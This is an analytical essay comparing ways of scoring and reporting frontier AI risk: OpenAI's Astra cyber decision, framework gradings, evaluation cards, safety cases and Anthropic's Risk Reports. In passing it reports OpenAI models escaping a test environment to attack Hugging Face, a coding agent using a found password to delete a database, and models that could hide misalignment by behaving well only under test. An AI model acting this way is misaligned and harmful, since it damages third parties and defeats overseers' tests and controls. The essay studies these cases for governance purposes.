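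On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinion. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved taking actions with software tools. It also planned to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

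OpenAI confirmed the level on September 1, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user account.

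In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities, followed by security professionals in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would face extra checks that might interrupt legitimate work. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI planned to release.

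OpenAI therefore took most of its action when it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, more than three weeks before the formal decision. This counts in favour of the approach, because the threshold gave OpenAI something to compare the early results with, and OpenAI accepted real burdens before the evidence was complete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

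Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is harder to establish. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate standards for a Critical model. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and let the rest continue under tighter controls. On August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Those requirements may well have been the standards the rule called for, but an outsider can't check, because *Path to Astra* mostly gives test results and goals for the safeguards, with no general pass mark. In 2025, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18 it was still promising to do so, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 definitions.

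OpenAI has made further changes in separate documents. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced that the company was working on a framework for written safety arguments during training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each stage from training to public release. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is looser than the 2025 arrangement, in which the group reviewed the Capabilities Report for every model the framework covered. OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

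### An attack the levels did not prevent

Less flattering evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

The level was arguably correct, since a model able to do this should be rated at least High. The problem was that the duties attached to the level applied to release and to large-scale use inside the company, while the attack happened during an evaluation of hacking skill. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the attack, but testers routinely remove such safeguards to find out what a model can do. Measuring the level was itself dangerous, and the rule included little about it beyond general security controls.

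OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. Before the incident, it focused on internal deployments and the main training runs, which the company considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI has since extended it. Even a precise rule, faithfully applied, can miss a danger because its writers did not think of the stage at which the danger would arise.

### Developers grade themselves

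OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, appoints the advisers and decides whether to release the product. A high level can delay a launch and limit sales, so the company has an interest in a low one. Its decisions on cybersecurity don't suggest that it was trying to avoid high levels, since twice in 2026 it acted on a higher level before it was certain. Outsiders know less about how strict it was with the models it placed below a threshold.

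Independent checks would help, but OpenAI's commitment to them has weakened. In 2023 it promised that qualified outsiders would audit the scorecard's tests, either by repeating them or by reviewing the methods. The 2025 version provides for outside tests when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, different senior people are in charge of different areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety. Constantin worried that no single team now looks at all the risks together. This matters for a scorecard divided by area, because OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the risks in different areas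 are likely to interact.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing six people in the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The first assessments cover the models' behaviour and the safeguards during training and internal use. The public could learn a good deal from them about whether the protections work, but OpenAI will still decide whether a model is High or Critical.

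### Redrawing the scale

A company that owns the scale can also change it. The clearest example is OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from the risks it tracks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi rejected the company's reasons. He accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking a model able to talk almost anyone into harming their own interests. His objection seems right to me for models at the top of the scale.

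 At that level, persuasion would be a tool for fraud and espionage as much as a problem for public debate.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, and has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. So the company has one list of risk areas for its own policy and a somewhat different one for regulators.

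Between 2023 and 2025, some thresholds became stricter and others looser. In 2023 a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit flaws in all software projects. In 2025 "many" well-defended critical systems were enough, so the level is easier to reach and the rule is stricter. The biology thresholds mostly became looser. In 2023 a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known weapon, and High if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat, even a weak one. In the 2025 version, helping amateurs with a known threat counts as High, and a new threat counts only if it is highly dangerous. The same model could therefore drop a level between the two editions without becoming safer.

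The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The company must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit the exception, but what OpenAI must do at the High level still depends partly on what its least careful rival does.

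### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Other AI companies also leave themselves room, as OpenAI does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They did the work at SaferAI, which also rates AI companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored every company on each. For each of the 780 scores, they quote the framework, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement, so readers can see why a company got its mark.

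Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice found at any of the companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

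The 54% makes it hard to argue that better commitments are impractical, since at least one company has already made each of them. The gap is widest in governance, where firms can copy arrangements from older industries. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The problem in analysis seems different. Even the best ideas of all twelve companies combined score only 39% there, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do this part well.

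Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. OpenAI's framework, for example, puts numbers on severe harm but gives no probability, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other filters may catch some of the remaining 8.5%. Whether that is sufficient depends on how likely a disaster OpenAI is prepared to accept, which the framework doesn't state. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the 2025 version clearer than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the parts on safeguards generally don't state how confident the company has to be.

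Vague wording may also have legal advantages. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to act "as appropriate" runs much less risk of being found in violation than one that writes a precise rule, because it is easier to prove that a precise rule was broken.

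The study acknowledges its limits. It graded what companies had written rather than what they did, and it checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was a good one. A company could score well and then ignore its framework, or score badly and still act with care when a dangerous model appeared. The scores also involve judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by a group that includes one of the same researchers.

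### The case for judgement

Developers have a reasonable answer to some of this. Fixed numerical rules work best when the measurements are stable, and tests of AI models quickly stop being useful. If OpenAI had written in 2025 that a perfect score on ExploitBench meant Critical, it would have had to decide what to do when the model might have seen the answers. Its staff instead built a new test, brought in experts and considered all the evidence together. A fixed rule would have been easier to audit but would have rested on weaker evidence.

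Judgement can also make a company stricter. A rule that required proof that a model had crossed a threshold would not have covered GPT-5.3-Codex in February or Astra on August 7. Stelling and colleagues concede that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, and that low scores may be natural in a young field.

But this argument supports flexibility in how companies judge evidence, while much of the study's criticism concerns flexibility in what they do afterwards. A company can let experts decide whether a model is Critical and still commit to what happens next. Without waiting for better tests, it could name the person who can stop a release, publish the safeguards required at each level before it needs them, and explain each change to the scale. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, which is hard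 to defend as a response to scientific uncertainty.

OpenAI now favours setting some limits across the industry instead of leaving them all to individual companies. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. A common scale would be harder for one company to change, and a careful company would lose less business to a careless one. The proposal suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI calls its nearest equivalent to an IQ. Because perplexity measures general ability, it could indicate when a model needs closer examination but not whether the danger was in biology or in hacking.

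### Models A and B under a rule

Before a committee can apply a rule to the two invented models, it has to decide where each level begins. Suppose the scores describe the models with their safeguards on, and that a score of 75 or more means Low risk, 50 to 74 Medium, 25 to 49 High, and below 25 Critical.

| Risk area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Low | Medium |
| Biology | Low | Medium |
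| Manipulation | High | Medium |
| Decision under the 2023 rule | Hold back | May release |

The models had the same average, but the 2023 rule treats them differently. Model A's good results in cyber and biology don't count in its favour, and its developer knows what to fix. The developer also knows how little it has to fix, because ten more points on manipulation would make the model Medium. It could then go on sale with a score of 50, while Model B has 73.

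This difference disappears under the 2025 framework, in which OpenAI no longer tracks manipulation. If neither model did much worse in the other two areas with its safeguards off, neither would reach High, and the committee would not have to act on either, including the one that scored 40.

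## The case for separate results without a total

A company that sets a rule for each risk area also decides which harms to track, and readers have to accept its choice. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a firm building a chatbot for teenagers lost the risk level it would have cared about most. A bank may worry more about leaks of customer data. Supporters of separate results conclude that no publisher can weigh these harms for everyone. They would show each result with enough context to interpret it and let readers weigh the harms themselves.

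### Nine categories and no score

Sherman and Eisenberg made an early proposal of this kind in 2023 at Credo AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI. Their profiles for corporate buyers and regulators use nine categories: abuse and misuse, compliance, environmental and societal impact, explainability and transparency, fairness and bias, long-term and existential risk, performance and robustness, privacy, and security. Sherman and Eisenberg accept some overlap between categories because they would rather list a danger twice than miss it. A credit-scoring system that discriminates, for example, raises problems of fairness, compliance and social impact.

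To write a profile, an assessor collects research papers, marketing material, independent tests and tests of similar systems. The assessor then works out what could go wrong in any use of the product, including uses the developer never intended. The finished profile runs to several pages, with benchmark results and a check against eight laws and standards. Its summary is a table with a row for each risk category and columns showing whether the risk applies to the system and whether the developer has done anything about it.

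A tick in that second column is weak evidence that the measure works. It means only that the developer did more than train the model purely for performance and run it on infrastructure chosen with little regard for risk. Most general-purpose chatbots would also have nearly all nine risks, so a buyer choosing between two of them would learn little from the table and would have to read the pages behind it.

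Sherman and Eisenberg considered using scores, but argued that without data on actual harm, a score depends on how the assessor weighs one risk against another and so reflects the assessor's biases. They admitted a related flaw in their own table, which gives a remote danger, such as a model learning to acquire resources for itself, as much space as an immediate one, such as racial stereotypes in hiring decisions. They kept the yes-or-no format because they thought it was more conservative, and hoped someone would develop a method for applying subjective weights openly.

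### Eight dimensions and three vetoes

A profile can include numbers if they share a scale. In September 2026, Raza, Radwan and colleagues proposed such a profile in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*. They rate a system on eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. The ratings apply to the whole system, including its tools and guardrails, not just the model.

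An assessor scores each test in the usual way for that test, then converts the result into a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). The conversion depends on the kind of measure. These are three of the six rules:

| Kind of measure | Band 0 | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, higher is better | Below 20% | 20% to below 40% | 40% to below 60% | 60% to below 80% | 80% or more |
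| Rate, lower is better | 40% or more | 20% to below 40% | 10% to below 20% | 5% to below 10% | Below 5% |
| Cost against a budget | Over budget | Up to 100% | Up to 75% | Up to 50% | Up to 25% |

A system that completes 72% of its tasks therefore gets a 3, and one with an error rate of 12% gets a 2. The bands for errors are narrower near zero, which makes sense because an increase from 3% to 12% usually matters more than one from 60% to 69%.

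Some of the other rules are odder. When a measure only ranks systems against each other, a system's band depends on which quarter of the group it falls in, so adding new systems can change its band. A system gets a 4 for refusals if it refuses between 85% and 95% of unsafe requests, and the band drops as the rate moves away from that range. A system that refused every unsafe request could therefore get a lower band than one that refused 90% of them. Raza and colleagues may want to discourage systems from refusing too much, but they already have a separate target of refusing at most 5% of safe requests.

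Three results override the usual conversion. If 20% or more of an agent's actions break a safety rule, its safety band is 0 whatever else it scored, and the assessor flags the system as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions. If an agent seeks confirmation for fewer than 80% of its high-impact or irreversible actions, its oversight band can't be higher than 1. This rule covers cases like the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. If a measure of the overlap between a benchmark and the model's training data reaches 0.40, the assessor discards that benchmark.

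As in the rule-based approach, the vetoes make a very bad result count however good the others are. But the cut-off is abrupt. On the usual scale for failures, an unsafe-action rate of 19% would fall in band 2, labelled "adequate", while a rate of 20% puts the whole dimension at 0. "Adequate" seems the wrong label for an agent when nearly one in five of its actions breaks a safety rule.

A dimension with no suitable test gets "not applicable" instead of a 0. Each score comes with a range, estimated by repeatedly resampling the test items and recording how much the average varies.

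Raza and colleagues don't add the eight bands together because capability benchmarks could dominate the total, and strong performance could then hide weak safety. This is a good argument against totals that include performance, like F5's risk-to-performance ratio, but a weaker one against a total made only of safety results. Their better argument against a safety-only total is that the right weights depend on how someone will use the system, which is why the framework has no default weights.

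The eight dimensions still combine many different results. Safety alone covers harmful answers, resistance to attack, dangerous capabilities and leaks of private data. A regulator who wanted to know about biological weapons would have to check the underlying test results, because biology and cyber share a band. Nobody has yet validated the framework across real deployments either, so it is unknown whether systems that score 3 for safety cause less harm than those that score 2.

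### The context beside a score

Even a separate result is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know how someone got it. Three organisations have published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool for finding discrepancies like this. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. The tool attaches four signals to the results rather than giving letter grades or pass marks.

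*Reproducibility* is whether an outsider could rerun the test. It requires only that the record include the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents also need a plan and limits for the run. *Completeness* is the proportion of 28 fields, such as purpose, scoring rules and known limitations, that are filled in for a benchmark. *Provenance* shows whether the score came from the developer or from someone independent. *Comparability* flags scores for the same model that differ by more than 5% between test setups or between organisations. That threshold is crude, because a gap of that size on a short test could be due to chance.

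Readers can switch between two views of the same record, which Reuel and colleagues refined through interviews with technical and policy staff. The research view lists each missing setting and the exact gap between conflicting scores. The summary view, shown by default, uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also explains what a benchmark measures, who it is for and what its main caveat is.

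Most published results fail even the modest test of reproducibility. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained about 17% of them. (Some developers may have published the settings somewhere the tool didn't collect them.)

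Independent confirmation is rare too. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the threshold. Some of these conflicts may come from mismatched records. For example, the tool lists two scores for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning: 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

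*Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from EvalEval, the coalition behind the tool, advises officials to treat a developer's safety score as a claim and check how much of the model's record comes from outsiders. Officials can responsibly say that the collection contains no safety tests for a model, but not that a model is the safest, and they should never treat a blank as a low score. This advice is sensible, but the guide is less careful about completeness. It presents completeness as a check on whether anyone tested the relevant risk areas, while Reuel and colleagues define it as how well a benchmark is documented. An official who followed the guide could see a high completeness figure and wrongly conclude that the model had been tested for all its dangers.

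Reuel and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that developers will pass off good documentation as proof of a good test. They hope that leaving out grades and pass marks will make this harder, but admit they can't fully prevent it.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a simpler proposal with nearly the same name. It proposes that developers put a short table wherever people download or use a model. Each row gives an ability or a safety feature, the benchmark, the metric, and the score under a standard way of prompting and any alternative. The sample card, for the open model OLMo 2, has nine rows for capabilities and one for safety. The safety score, 80.6, combines six datasets on different aspects of safety, so readers can't see how the model did on each, even though the card is meant to show separate results. Developers would also choose their own benchmarks. Dhar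 and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a company satisfies a disclosure rule with incomplete or flattering results.

### What developers leave out

Two settings and a source are enough for a quick check but not for a decision about biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then drew up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* a longer list for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how testers got the best out of the model, how the model performed, how humans or another comparison performed, and what the developer concluded.

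One criterion is what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. In an invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test, and a developer announces before testing that a lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only slight evidence of danger and would call for more tests. A result on one side of a threshold can therefore be much stronger evidence than a result on the other side, which a band from 0 to 4 can't show.

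Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since fully describing a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. They also stress that the list covers only reporting. A developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test or a dangerous model, as long as the report let outsiders see that the test was bad or the model dangerous.

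Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the list to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives that depend, for instance, on whether people or software graded the answers, which leaves 23 to compare. Sixteen of these were each met in full or in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question from any test, full details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

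Some of the omissions could change how a reader judges the danger. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, so o3 looked no more capable. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended asking for all the correct answers, which is harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation when OpenAI wrote the report, but it would have helped to note that scores on the easier format might have reached a ceiling.

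Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests, and on three more the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model, which makes the model look better by comparison. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether they tested memory for facts or the ability to plan.

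All three people who wrote the comparison also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might judge some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They picked some of the most detailed reports of the time, so reports from the rest of the industry were probably worse. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has generally become more detailed since then.

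Readers also need to know about the testers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every report state who ran the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Reports should also justify the main choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each point, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on selection, pay and conflicts of interest.

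Access matters because a tester who has two days with a safeguarded model will find less than one who has two months with the safeguards off. Only seven of the 20 reports described the testers' access or resources. None specified what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

This context takes up space. Up to 18 of the STREAM criteria apply separately to every test, so a report on six tests could need more than a hundred answers, which is too many for a summary. The two views in Evaluation Cards are a reasonable compromise, because a busy reader sees a sentence or two and anyone who doubts them can look up the details.

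### The reader's private total

A committee that receives eight bands still has to make a yes-or-no decision. Its members may combine the bands in their heads, using weights that nobody can check because the members never state them and may not be aware of them. Someone who has just dealt with a data leak might count privacy double, while a colleague might ignore it. A published total at least applies the same weights to every model, and critics can challenge those weights if the publisher reveals them.

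Raza and colleagues answer this by allowing a weighted total for a particular decision, provided that whoever makes it declares the weights before scoring, records them with the evidence and justifies them for the intended use. Declaring the weights first matters because a committee that has already seen the results can choose weights that favour the model it wants. Sherman and Eisenberg hoped for something similar, and the slider in the Systemic Risk Index already lets users set one weight openly.

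Separate results work well for a release committee or a purchasing team, which can write down its own weights and defend them to an auditor. They also improve on published totals like F5's index, whose formula outsiders can't see. Some decisions need no weights, because one model does at least as well as the other on every row.

The answer is less convincing for a security chief with dozens of requests or a journalist on a deadline, because neither is likely to declare weights in advance. Both may end up with a private total, which was the objection. Publishers could help by offering a few sets of weights for common uses, such as customer service or software development, next to the separate results. They would then make some of the reader's judgements, but the reader could see them and choose others.

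### Models A and B side by side

For the two invented models, a profile would keep the three scores apart and add where each came from. Suppose the context is as follows:

| Risk area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 90 (developer's own test, settings not published) | 70 (independent test, settings published) |
| Biology | 85 (developer's own test, settings not published) | 72 (independent test, settings published) |
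| Manipulation | 40 (independent test, settings published) | 73 (independent test, settings published) |

Of Model A's three results, the two best now deserve the least trust, and the low manipulation score is the best documented. A company that wants to use the model for code review would be wise to have someone else repeat the cyber test first.

The bands make the comparison less clear. If each score is read as a rate where higher is better, Model A gets 4, 4 and 2, and Model B gets 3 in every area. Model A's 40 only just counts as "adequate", and a 39 would have been "below expectations". Adding the bands gives 10 for Model A and 9 for Model B, so a reader might prefer Model A, although the original scores have the same average.

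## The case for a written argument instead of a score

A buyer can't work out from the scores or the bands how much harm Model A would do, because that depends on where the buyer deploys it. People who favour a written argument think that risk comes from who uses a model, how a company deploys it and what other safeguards are in place, and that a decision-maker therefore needs the reasoning that connects the test results to a particular use.

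*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a capability as a source of risk, not a risk in itself. For a hospital to lose its patient records, somebody has to want to attack it and its defences have to fail. A model could therefore get better at every hacking test without causing more such attacks.

### A safety case for one claim

Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

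A safety case starts with a claim about what is safe and in what setting. It then presents evidence, such as test results, inspections and records, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. A good case also lists the conditions under which it fails, so readers know when to stop relying on it.

Suppose a hospital wants patients to book appointments by chatting with Model B, the invented model with the weaker cyber score. A short safety case for one claim might look like this.

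| Part | What the hospital's security team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | An outsider cannot use the booking assistant to read, change or lock patient records. |
| Argument | An attacker may well talk the model into misbehaving. But the assistant can only list free appointments and book one, and its account cannot open the records system. An attacker with full control of the model could fill up the calendar and do nothing worse. |
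| Evidence | An engineer checked every permission on the assistant's account. Outside testers had full control of the model's output for two weeks and did not reach the records. |
| Conditions under which it fails | Someone gives the assistant a new tool or a more powerful account, or the booking and records systems start to share a server. |

The team assumed that the model would fail and relied on the system around it, so this case doesn't use Model B's score of 70 and would also work for Model A.

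A sceptical reader can also find a gap in the argument. The engineer checked the assistant's own user account, but not whether someone had left another password where the assistant could find it. That is roughly how the coding agent in the PocketOS incident got the power to delete a database. The hospital can close the gap with another check. A reader who distrusts a B grade has much less to examine, because the grade doesn't include the steps that led to it.

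### Putting numbers on the argument

The booking assistant is an easy case because its safety depends mostly on one barrier. Many threats have no such barrier, only a series of steps at which an attacker might fail, so the argument needs probabilities. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. In a landmark 1975 study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke reactor accidents into smaller failures, estimated how likely each was, and combined the estimates.

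Jackson and colleagues describe a similar method for AI, developed by Malcolm Murray and others. The modellers choose a scenario and estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They first use historical data to make these estimates for attempts without AI. Then they ask experts how a model's test results should change each estimate.

Here is an invented chain in which criminals with little hacking skill use a public chatbot to attack hospitals in one country. Each percentage assumes that the previous step succeeded.

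| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 |
| The criminals get round the chatbot's safeguards | 10% |
| They break into the hospital's network | 5% |
| They reach the patient records before anyone notices | 20% |
| The hospital cannot restore the records from backups | 50% |

The expected number of successful attacks per year is

200 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.1

or one every ten years. If each attack costs $20 million, the expected damage is $2 million a year. Some of this would happen anyway. If the same criminals would manage 0.04 attacks a year without the chatbot, it is responsible for the other 0.06.

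Suppose the experts are confident about every step except the safeguards, where they think the figure could be anything from 2% to 30%. The result ranges from 0.02 to 0.3 attacks a year, or from one every fifty years to about one every three. A government willing to accept one attack every five years would allow the chatbot if it used the central estimate and refuse it if it used the high one.

The government could pay for better tests of the safeguards and help hospitals improve their backups. If better backups cut the last step from 50% to 25%, the range would fall to between 0.01 and 0.15, and even the high estimate would be acceptable. Nobody would get the idea of improving backups from the chatbot's scores, because backups are not part of the chatbot.

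In a full risk model every step has a range, and a computer recalculates the result thousands of times, as in CORTEX.

### What risk models cannot yet do

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the problems with this approach, mostly as it applies to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. Perhaps the most serious problem is that nobody can check the models' results. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in these risk models haven't happened, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for enough disasters to test the models would defeat their purpose.

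Most current risk models also rely on the assumption that the steps are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the hospital chain, suppose the chatbot is equally likely to be weak, with success rates of 2% for breaking in and 8% for going unnoticed, or strong, with rates of 8% and 32%. The averages are still 5% and 20%, but the expected number of attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.136 because a strong chatbot is better at both steps. Modellers could estimate these connections, but the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

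The chain also covers only one way of attacking a hospital. Because modellers can't list every scenario, workshop participants thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. A safety case needs some assurance that the risk is no higher than stated, which a lower bound doesn't provide. Jackson and colleagues accept that lower bounds are less suited to setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe.

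The inputs are uncertain too. A benchmark score doesn't give the probability that a real criminal gets into a real network, so experts have to estimate it from the score, and few people know both hacking and AI well enough. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts, which is circular when the risk being estimated comes from language models. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it also gets harder to know what they could do without it, which is the baseline for comparison. Attackers and defenders both adapt, so a chain can go out of date within months.

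Small changes to uncertain inputs can sometimes reverse a risk model's conclusion. The workshop's main answer was to build several models on different assumptions and compare them. Two models may give very different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that better backups would help more than stricter filters. Trials in which novices attempt one step with and without AI could check part of a chain of steps. For now, this suggests that risk models are more useful for choosing between defences than for certifying that a product is safe. Jackson and Murray, who both worked on the paper, each led one of the two methods it compares, which makes its account of the methods' weaknesses more convincing.

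### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has published long arguments of this kind, mostly in words. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for regular Risk Reports. Earlier versions worked more like OpenAI's framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that those versions defined capability levels with required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced the previous version on February 24, 2026.

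Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Its summary for decision-makers is a three-page table with a column for each of four threats. The rows briefly describe the threat, the relevant models and their capabilities, the safeguards and the plans for improvement, and the last row gives a rating.

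| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new types of such weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

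Below the table, Anthropic concludes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". The summary therefore describes the risks in words and gives no probability for "very low". The policy calls for two estimates of each risk: how much Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The two estimates could differ a lot, because one careless company among many may add little to the total. The table has only one rating per threat, so readers have to look for the distinction in the main text.

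Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a written argument adds. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend, contains eight numbered claims. The third is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. The sixth is only that, if the models do have such misalignment, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Much of the reassurance about misalignment therefore depends on the third claim.

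Anthropic supports that claim with four narrower ones, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. In each, Anthropic concludes that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them would undermine the tests of current models and probably the experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists this possibility among the section's limitations, but a reader who saw only a rating of "low" wouldn't know to ask about it.

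A written argument can also include doubts about the tests themselves. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A top score on such a test would look the same whether the model could barely achieve it or was capable of much more.

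### Arguments for regulators and for training

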